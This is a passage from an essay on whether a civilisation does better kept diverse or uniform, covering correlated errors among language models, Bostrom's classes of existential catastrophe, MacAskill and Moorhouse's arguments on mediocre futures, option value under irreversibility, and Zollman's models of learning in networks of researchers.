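The firms will use the algorithm anyway. A firm whose rival uses recruiters gets the star 47.2% of the time with the algorithm and 44.5% without it. If the rival uses the algorithm, the figures are 44% and 43.1%. Each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and each gets the star 44% of the time, instead of the 44.5% they would get if both used recruiters.

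Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that picks second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The loss arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters, because a nearly perfect algorithm would make up for the missing second opinion.

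Five years later Raghavan was less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Raghavan and the philosopher Hedden accept that several independent algorithms make better use of information than one algorithm of similar quality. But they point out that a single system could contain all of the different algorithms and combine their rankings, and would do at least as well as the algorithms used separately, and often better. They are unsure whether anyone could build such a system in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the losses in a hiring market of this kind and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

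The combined system resembles Bostrom's good singleton, which maintains a variety of societies within itself. A central authority could collect independent opinions before it acted, which would answer the objection about information. But the danger of a common-cause failure would remain, because a faulty update to the combining program would affect everyone, however varied its algorithms were.

### Do AI models fail together?

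Countries that used AI from different companies to run their courts and power stations could still suffer a common failure, because research suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found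 that mistakes became more alike as models improved, using a measure that takes account of how confident each model is as well as which answers it gives.

Those comparisons with chance somewhat overstate the support for the thesis, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the choices of the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average across ten sets of questions, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

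The overlap is also large in work that people already give to language models. For example, companies use AI judges to decide which of two answers is better, and these judges often agree with each other.

 

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges of this kind. Each was correct 91–93% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of ten judges built from smaller, less accurate models had a correlation of only 0.21.

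A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent judges:

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For the ten smaller judges this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, and for the three leading models 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. Each added judge helps less than the one before, as each added society does in the ten-society model. At a correlation of 0.56, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, which made eleven judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But the mixed group was less accurate, with a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

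Other tasks give similar results, with one exception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, errors correlated at 0.59 between different models, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though the correlation was 0.90 among a group of other models. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so two models can be nearly independent on one kind of task and closely alike on another.

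How often every model fails at once matters most for the survival of civilisation, and it can't be worked out from correlations between pairs of models. For example, three models might answer four questions, with all three getting the first question wrong and each getting a different one of the remaining questions wrong. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong on one question in four, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on one question in four, twice the one in eight expected from independent errors.

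*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They did so on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, although a statistical model fitted to all of their pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. Even so, the finding suggests that pairwise correlations may understate the chance that every model fails at once.

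A simulation by Kim and colleagues closely resembles the ten-society model. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Some of those applicants probably suited the job badly, and as Hedden and Raghavan stress, the number of people left without work depends on the number of jobs rather than the number of algorithms. But the simulation shows that twenty separate decisions may give applicants little protection against being rejected by every firm.

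Models also produce similar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models a hundred open-ended requests and found that different models' answers had an average similarity of 71–82% on a measure of meaning. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that answers to the same request score highly even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, 20–32% still passed the 80% similarity mark used in the original study. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also found the river metaphor in about 80% of the answers they collected from 15 newer models. But neither team compared the models with people, who may also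 favour that metaphor.

Tieman and Markou found that models shared more errors when their answers had more textual patterns in common. Similarity in meaning made little difference, as models whose answers were close in meaning shared about as many errors as models whose answers were far apart. To measure shared patterns, they ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common, and then corrected for how often each character appeared. Pairs of models with the least in common on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. This is a correlation among existing models, so it doesn't prove that making models write differently would reduce the errors they share.

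Errors on exam questions are weak evidence of how societies would fail over a century, but these tests do make a common-cause fraction of 5% look optimistic for societies that hand their essential systems to AI. In the ten-society model, the correlation between two societies' collapses is roughly equal to the common-cause fraction. At the leading judges' correlation of 0.56, the chance of total collapse would be over 5%, so the uniform system, with its 2% chance, would be safer. Buying from several AI developers would not be enough to prevent this if their models had the same blind spots.

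### Similarity and connection

A sceptic may object that most disasters spread because societies are connected, whether or not they are alike. A bank failure in one country can ruin lenders in another with quite different laws. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technological progress makes civilisation steadily more fragile by making each system depend on more of the others. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from neighbours if it lost them. A modern one needs satellites, microchips and remote servers. If a farm needs three things, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, it has a 3% chance of stopping. If it needs a hundred, the chance is 63%.

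Manheim's argument assumes, among other things, that people will keep choosing efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system and that weak points will remain hard to find. He acknowledges that computer networks are an exception, because engineers designed them to withstand failures. But his main point about dependence is sound, and variety doesn't solve the problem, since the hundred things the farm needs are already very different from one another.

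Similarity and connection are separate properties, and each can cause a disaster without the other.

| | Alike | Different |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected** | Blight spreads between fields of the same vulnerable maize | A chip factory closes, and countries with different governments all run short |
| **Separate** | Two isolated power grids run copies of one AI system, and the same rare input shuts down both | A flood ruins one society and leaves the rest alone |

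The maize blight needed both properties, since the wind carried the spores from field to field and the Texas trait determined which plants they killed. Either isolation or a different kind of seed would have stopped the disease. For the two power grids, isolation is useless and only a different system would help. The objection doesn't refute Premise 2, because that premise concerns the left-hand column of the table, but it does limit how much safety variety can provide.

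Suppose that each separate collapse in the ten-society model has a 1% chance of causing all the other societies to collapse, through war, refugees or the loss of essential trade. The chance of total collapse then rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If the chance of such a cascade is 1.6%, the total reaches 2%, and the ten diverse societies lose their advantage over the uniform system. Adding more societies would then increase the risk, because each is another place where a cascade could start. Each is also another potential source of the dangers that any single actor can trigger.

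Cutting every connection between societies would be a mistake too, because survivors of a disaster couldn't get help from elsewhere to rebuild. If butterflies never left their meadows, they would die out one group at a time, because none would arrive to replace a group that was lost. Societies need enough contact to send help after a disaster, and enough independence to keep going when their neighbours can't. Stores of food and spare parts help with both, because a society can live off them when its suppliers fail and send those suppliers some afterwards.

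## What is lost when a mediocre path becomes permanent

Citizens live contentedly under the flawed constitution for ever, and it never causes a war or a famine. Their only loss is that they could have had much better lives. According to Premise 3, which concerns this kind of loss, nobody yet knows which path is best, so a civilisation that commits early gives up the chance to find out. How much that matters depends on how much worse a pleasant future is than the best one available, and on whether people who kept their options open would use them well.

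### Catastrophe without a disaster

Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined them in relation to *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
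| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A world government bans research for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but the result is very bad and nobody can repair it | Machines that feel nothing inherit the galaxy |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them | A later war destroys a flourishing civilisation |

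Neither permanent stagnation nor flawed realisation requires anyone to die early. With a large enough shortfall, the world under the flawed constitution would count as permanent stagnation if the limit on altering minds held back technology in general, and as flawed realisation if everything else kept advancing.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he describes as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". Although the definition refers to humanity, Convergence Analysis points out in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that Ord also leaves room for the value of other animals and of whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

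The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. These can differ. Suppose the citizens could repeal the limit by a simple majority, but there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that they ever will. Their future is worth 100 if they repeal it and 10 if they don't. Their potential is intact, because a future worth 100 is still open to them, but the expected value of their future is only 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 10, or about 10. The case for keeping options open has to use expected value, because an option that people will almost certainly never take is worth almost nothing.

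### How one mistake could forfeit most of the value

In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that more value may be lost to mediocrity than to extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a typical surviving future is worth 10% of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. Removing every threat to survival would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of that best future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. These figures are close to MacAskill's own views. They compare only the sizes of the two problems, and he thinks mediocrity is probably harder to reduce.

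The figure of 10% looks strange at first, because it is easy to describe a future that sounds nearly perfect. In the essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, and all are very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of different futures. A future is half as good as the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is less than half as good as the best feasible future would therefore hope for that gamble over a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, and note that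 someone could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to impose it on other people.

They defend the low valuation by listing mistakes that a rich, happy society could make without noticing. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and so lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human control. It might settle too little of space, or fill it with billions of identical lives when variety was part of what mattered. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, which is roughly what the drafters of the flawed constitution did. Often there is no cautious choice. A galaxy of blissful minds with no friends or knowledge is close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

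History supports the idea that people miss such mistakes. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjection of women, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today, religious conservatives, opponents of abortion, socialists and environmentalists each believe that the world is in the middle of a moral catastrophe, though they disagree about which one. If any of them is right, billions of people are now making a grave mistake. These examples are good evidence for the first half of premise 3, that nobody knows which path is best, but they don't show how much value a mistake destroys.

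For that, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each with a score from 0 to 1, and the world under the flawed constitution scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth. Its average score is a respectable 0.74. Its value is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

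If the contented world had also scored 0.9 on the fifth factor, its value would have been 0.59. One lasting mistake removed eight-ninths of that value, which is enough to make this world an existential catastrophe.

The model also shows how rare excellent futures would be if they arose by chance. Suppose each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The table compares multiplying the scores with averaging them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the first three figures in the right-hand column, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

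| | Scores averaged | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Value that a quarter of futures exceed | 0.59 | 0.034 |
| Value that one future in a thousand exceeds | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Chance of reaching at least half of that last value | 69% | 1.6% |

How much is lost therefore depends almost entirely on whether to multiply the factors that make a future valuable. Multiplication suits factors that are worthless without one another, such as population size and the capacity for experience, but it suits other factors less well. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with one flaw to a person who has everything but suffers from severe depression or chronic pain. Such a person may be much worse off than their other advantages suggest, but few people would say that the suffering cancels nearly all the value of their friendships and work.

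The table's figures also depend on the five scores being independent, but a society that reasons well about happiness will probably reason well about freedom. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the chance in the last row rises from 1.6% to 13%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the random draws in their model leave out anyone who is trying to do well. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet there are many aeroplanes because engineers aim to build them. The model supports the claim that the target is small, but it doesn't show whether people will aim at it and hit it. MacAskill thinks most people are unlikely to, though groups that want different things might each get much of what they value through moral trade.

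### Moral views that reject the argument

The simplest way to reject the argument is to hold that common-sense utopia is good enough. Someone might think that what matters is people living as they wish, so a future in which everyone does can't be missing most of what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if many futures are nearly the best by its standards, and *fussy* if few are. They try to work out which kinds of moral theory could be easygoing.

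On some moral theories, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the best-known example. These theories are fussy, in that a society can achieve most of the possible value only by using most of the available resources, and using them in almost exactly the best way. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on these theories an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what it could have.

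An easygoing theory therefore needs a ceiling on how much value is possible, low enough for common-sense utopia to come near it. A ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole doesn't help, because the universe probably contains so many other civilisations that humanity can change the total only slightly. Within such a small range, each extra bit of good counts for about as much as the last, so in practice the theory works as though there were no ceiling.

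If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. One option is to total them separately, apply a ceiling to each, and subtract the bad from the good. This makes the theory extremely sensitive to suffering. If common-sense utopia around a single star is more than halfway to the ceiling on good, an equal quantity of suffering is more than halfway to the ceiling on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose most of its value if one star's worth of its resources went to something terrible.

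The other option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. The resulting theory really is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it nearly ideal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible group of theories is easygoing. A defender of common-sense utopia can reason in the opposite direction. If they are more confident that common-sense utopia is close to ideal than they are in any theory about how to add up goods across galaxies, they can treat the conflict as a reason to distrust the theories. MacAskill and Guive Assadi acknowledge in their paper for Forethought that it would never be common sense to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia and accept a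 99.9% risk of painless extinction for the sake of an even better future.

The argument also assumes that futures can be ranked on a single numerical scale, so it gives people who deny this no reason to accept its conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside without calling them unreasonable.

Someone who is unsure which theory is right will reach an intermediate answer. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal weight to three theories. On one, which has no ceiling, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and on the other two, which have ceilings, it is worth 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia would barely count as mostly great. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on all three theories. They think the theory without a ceiling should count for more, which would lower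 the figure.

### Between catastrophe and success

If nearly every lasting mistake forfeited nearly all of the future's value, preventing existential catastrophes would be enough to protect against mediocrity. Bostrom proposed a rule, *Maxipok*, that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by Assadi and MacAskill, challenges this rule, arguing that it is right only if futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one excellent, with very little in between, and no one can change that.

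The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. One part comes from changing the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe:

change in value = (change in chance × old value) + (new chance × change in value if no catastrophe)

The world government described earlier removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of civilisation from 100 to 95. The first part is therefore 0.01 × 100 = +1, and the second is 1 × (−5) = −5. Under Maxipok, only the +1 counts, so the world government is the better choice.

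Forethought considers three reasons to expect futures to fall into two clusters, one near the best achievable and one near zero value. One is that any decent civilisation may drift towards the best arrangement once it gets close enough. An immortal dictator is a counterexample, because he could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. Another is that value may have a low ceiling that most surviving civilisations would approach. But badness seems to have no matching floor, since a hell ten times the size is plausibly ten times as bad, so bad futures would be spread over an enormous range instead of clustering near zero.

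The best use of resources may instead be more than a thousand times as good as nearly all the likely alternatives, so that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But sensations such as loudness and brightness rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus. Forethought doesn't take a side, and notes that even if the best use is vastly better, dividing space among different groups could still leave the future anywhere between these two outcomes.

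Some readers have defended Bostrom by pointing out that he offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. Such a rule can fail in the case of the world government and still be the best one available, and Forethought doesn't show that people would do better by following a broader one. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival powers could agree not to destroy the world much more easily than they could agree on which values should shape it.

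Other defenders make a milder claim, that most lock-ins that reduce the future's value at all reduce it by more than 90%. The five-factor model partly supports this. About 81% of its futures are worth less than a tenth of the value that only one future in a thousand exceeds. But about 18% are worth between a tenth and a half of that value, and there is no cluster of excellent futures. Anyone who accepts the model should expect most mediocre lock-ins to be existential catastrophes, but should still care whether a future is worth a tenth of that value or a third.

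A cleverer defence is that humanity only needs to survive until it has settled many regions of space, because nothing anyone does in one region will then change the average outcome much. Suppose that ten thousand regions each turn out to be worth 0 or 100, with equal chances and independently of one another. Their average will nearly always fall between 49 and 51. But something that affected every region before settlement could change the average much more. Better values among the first settlers might raise each region's chance of success from 50% to 60%, which would raise the average from about 50 to about 60 however many regions there were. The regions would also not be independent if all the settlers came from one uniform civilisation. They would carry the same mistake with them, and the average could easily be zero.

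### What an open choice is worth

Two economics papers published in 1974 explained why people should be slow to do things they can't undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Development destroys the area for good, while preserving it leaves both choices open. If better information is coming, development prevents anyone from acting on it, and an ordinary comparison of averages leaves out this loss. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and neither result depends on a dislike of risk. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

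The same reasoning applies to whole ways of life. Suppose a civilisation can choose between two systems. System A is worth 60. System B is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and which one will become clear later.

- Committing to A gives 60.
- Committing to B gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.
- Keeping both open and choosing later gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

The option is worth 80 − 60 = 20, before subtracting any losses from waiting. A planner who compared only the averages, 60 and 50, would commit to A and, half the time, prevent civilisation from reaching a world worth 100.

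The option has value only because the news could change the decision. If B were worth either 55 or 45, A would be better in both cases and waiting would gain nothing. If B had only a 10% chance of being worth 100, waiting would give 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, and the option would be worth 4. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, adds that being able to reverse a decision is useless to people who are already certain or who have no way of learning more. Premise 3 therefore requires that today's best guess is unreliable and that people can eventually improve on it.

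Permanence is also a matter of degree. The essay defines the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of what it costs to go back, and gives the example of a white cloth, which is easy to dye black and hard to make white again. Suppose the civilisation starts with A and could later switch to B at a cost of 10. It would switch in the half of cases where B is worth 100, and could expect

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 75

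That is only 5 less than it would get by keeping both fully open. The expected value falls as the loss from leaving rises. At a loss of 40, the civilisation no longer has any reason to leave and is no better off than if it had locked A in. A path can therefore become effectively permanent without any AI police, if people would lose as much by leaving it as they would gain.

### Successors who choose badly

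The figure of 80 assumes that whoever makes the later choice gets it right. Suppose instead that they pick the better system with probability *r*. If B turns out to be worth 100, they get 100 with probability *r* and 60 otherwise. If B turns out to be worthless, they get 60 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise. On average, waiting yields

30 + 50*r*

This beats committing to A only if *r* is above 0.6. Successors who chose by coin toss would get 55 on average, so a civilisation that expects such successors should settle for A now.

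Successors could choose badly without being wicked or stupid. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who can design their children's preferences might make those children thoroughly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The children might then have no interest in the evidence for a better path, even if it was available to all of them.

A common argument for preventing extinction is that later generations can always end civilisation if it proves to be a bad thing, while nobody can bring it back. Some people whose main concern is to prevent futures full of suffering have a more serious objection. They reply that the option to end civilisation is least useful in the worst futures, where it is most needed, because the cruel or indifferent agents in power won't stop to reflect on whether civilisation should continue. The people who would reflect are in charge only in futures that are already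 going fairly well.

This objection undermines the use of a single *r*. Let *g* be the chance that successors choose correctly when B is good, and *b* the chance that they do when B is bad. Waiting then yields

30 + 20*g* + 30*b*

Suppose *g* is 0.95 but *b* is only 0.3, because the people who run B seize control of the decision when B is bad. The average of *g* and *b* is 0.625, above the threshold of 0.6, so waiting looks worthwhile under the simpler formula, which values it at about 61. The true value is 30 + 19 + 9 = 58, so committing to A is better.

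Even the critics think the option still has some value. Later generations will know more about the world, and new considerations could change which dangers they regard as the worst. Some dangers would also remain after a long period of careful reflection, and somebody would have to be there to deal with them.

Successors who ignored all the evidence and stayed with A would have *g* = 0 and *b* = 1 in the formula, and would get 60, the same as from committing to A. Waiting does worse than commitment only if successors can move to B when they shouldn't. A civilisation that doubts its successors could therefore keep A as the default and require strong evidence before anyone leaves it. Its successors would miss some improvements, but most of their errors would leave them no worse off than if they had been committed to A.

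The objection also has less force against premise 3 than against the argument about extinction. Extinction leaves nobody to make a mistake, whereas a lock-in makes somebody's present judgement permanent, and present rulers can be cruel or indifferent too. If today's rulers were as likely to lock in B as A, an early commitment would be worth 55 on average, and waiting would be better whenever *r* exceeded 0.5. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether successors would choose better than the people who would otherwise decide now. They plausibly would when the danger is an honest mistake, as with the flawed constitution. When the danger is that tyrants will inherit the choice, leaving it to the future may be worse.

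### One flexible society or several different ones

The example of A and B leaves out how people learn the truth about B. Sometimes study is enough. But if people can learn what B is like only by living under it, a society that keeps A while it waits will never find out, even if its constitution is easy to amend. A *flexible* civilisation can change course, like the world whose single constitution lapses every thirty years. A *diverse* one has several alternatives running at the same time, like the permanently divided galaxy. Each of these examples has only one of the two properties.

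A flexible but uniform civilisation can test B only by moving its whole population to a system with an even chance of being worthless. A diverse civilisation can test B in one society while the rest stay with A. MacAskill wants civilisation to be both flexible and diverse. He uses the word *viatopia* for a condition in which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that many moral outlooks would flourish in this condition and many futures would remain open.

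Running more alternatives raises the quality of the best one. Suppose that *N* societies each try a different system, and that each system's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best is

*N* ÷ (*N* + 1)

One trial gives 0.5, two give 0.67, ten give 0.91 and a hundred give only 0.99. The gains shrink quickly, so on this assumption a handful of societies provides most of the benefit.

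The result is quite different if a system's value is the product of five such scores, as in *No Easy Eutopia*.

| Systems tried | Best, if values are spread evenly | Best, if values are products of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

When excellent systems are rare, the expected best of ten trials is more than four times as good as the expected result of one, and the expected best of a hundred is more than twice as good as that of ten. So people who are fussy about the future have more reason than easygoing people to want many experiments. The figures in both columns hold only if the trials are independent. Ten societies that all copied their system from the same place would count as one trial, with an expected best of 0.5 or 0.03.

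The formula gives the value of the best society, not of civilisation as a whole. While the trials last, the average society still gets 0.5. Civilisation reaches 0.91 only if the other nine societies can tell which one is doing best, want to copy it, are free to do so, and can make its system work at home. If four of the nine copy it, the average rises to 0.68. If they copy one of the ten at random, it stays at 0.5. If every power in a galaxy were stuck with its first constitution, one lucky region would have the best system for ever, and its neighbours would gain nothing from the discovery. Societies do sometimes copy what works, but how much civilisation gains depends on how reliably they do it.

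Waiting for the results also does harm, because people have to live in the bad systems while the trials go on. In the example, half of the societies score below 0.5. For anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, that harm could outweigh every later benefit. On longer timescales, the delay itself matters much less. If civilisation will last a million years and the trials take a thousand, then even if those thousand years were worth nothing, the loss would be a tenth of a per cent of the total.

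Extra danger during the delay matters much more than lost time. In the example of systems A and B, suppose that keeping both open adds some risk of extinction that committing to A would avoid. If successors always choose correctly, waiting is worth 80 to those who survive, so it is better than committing to A as long as the added risk is below 25%. At that limit, waiting is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, the same as committing to A. If successors choose correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 70 to those who survive and the limit falls to about 14%. If they choose correctly 65% of the time, it is worth 62.5 and the limit is 4%.

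## Whether differing societies correct each other's errors

Trying several systems side by side helps civilisation only if people find out which one works best and can then adopt it. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for such trials in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that while people remain imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living", because only practice can prove what a way of life is worth. Mill mainly wanted to protect individuals from pressure to conform, but he also applied the argument to nations. He credited Europe's progress to the differences among its peoples, and he thought China had stopped improving because it had made its people alike.

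MacAskill extends the idea to the whole future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms and institutions gradually win out over worse ones. People could try out Marxist, environmentalist or anarchist government in charter cities, which have their own laws. Free speech would let everyone argue about the results. Fairly free migration would let people move where they preferred, and their choices would be some evidence of which places were better. MacAskill admits that such a world might have to lock in a few rules, such as free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in.

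For one society to correct the errors of others, it must live differently (variation), the others must be able to tell that it is doing better (comparison), and they must be free to copy it or move there (adoption). Suppose one country had refused the flawed constitution's limit on altering human minds, and its people's lives became far richer. Foreigners would have to hear about this and recognise it as an improvement, even though it might look to them like a mass delusion. They would then have to change their own constitution or emigrate, and AI police could stop them from doing either.

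Divided Germany went through all three steps, but slowly. From 1949, two governments ran different economies in what had recently been one country. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television. East Germans had compared the two systems decades before they were able to adopt the Western one in 1990.

Comparison was unusually easy in that case, because nearly everyone wanted higher wages and the freedom to travel. Moral errors are harder to see, especially when their victims can't leave or complain. A visitor to the United States in 1850 who compared only the wealth of free families might have concluded that slavery did no harm. Agreement between societies is also a poor guide if they reached it by copying one another. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) likewise argues that consensus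 among researchers is weaker evidence the more they share data, methods and collaborators.

### Learning more by sharing less

Seeing every other society's results at once can make a society more likely to settle on the wrong answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman shows how this can happen in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He imagines four medical researchers comparing an old treatment, which they understand well, with a new one that is in fact better. They start with different estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better, and each uses whichever treatment looks more promising, so only the two optimists test the new one. By bad luck, both get discouraging results, each of which had a 40% chance of appearing if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

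| Researcher | Estimate at the start | Estimate after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

All four now favour the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have carried on testing.

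Zollman then simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher used the treatment they thought better and updated their estimate from their own results and those of their contacts. A run ended when everyone had given up on the new treatment or everyone was more than 99.99% sure it was better. Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher saw the results of two neighbours, with a network in which everyone saw everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer.

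In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that stubbornness could have the same benefit as limited contact. Researchers who begin with extreme opinions take longer to give up on an idea, so somebody keeps testing it. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. The benefit comes from *transient diversity*, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to prevent a hasty mistake and then ends.

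The advantage of sharing less was fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of assumptions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round, raising the new treatment's rate to 51% shrank the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated it. Larger groups also gained little from sharing less. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring found it every time but needed 1,977 rounds.

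Limiting contact helps only when learning is hard, because the group is small, each round brings little data, or the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Researchers can keep exploring unpopular options, or demand more evidence before dropping one. Some temporary diversity was necessary in every model they discuss.

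Civilisation may well be in the hard range, because there are few societies, a constitution may take a generation to show its effects, and wars and harvests obscure them. But if each round took 25 years, a hundred fully connected societies would settle the question in 500 years, while a hundred connected in a ring would take nearly 50,000. Societies that want to avoid a hasty consensus would do better to share their results freely and make sure that a few of them keep trying unpopular systems.

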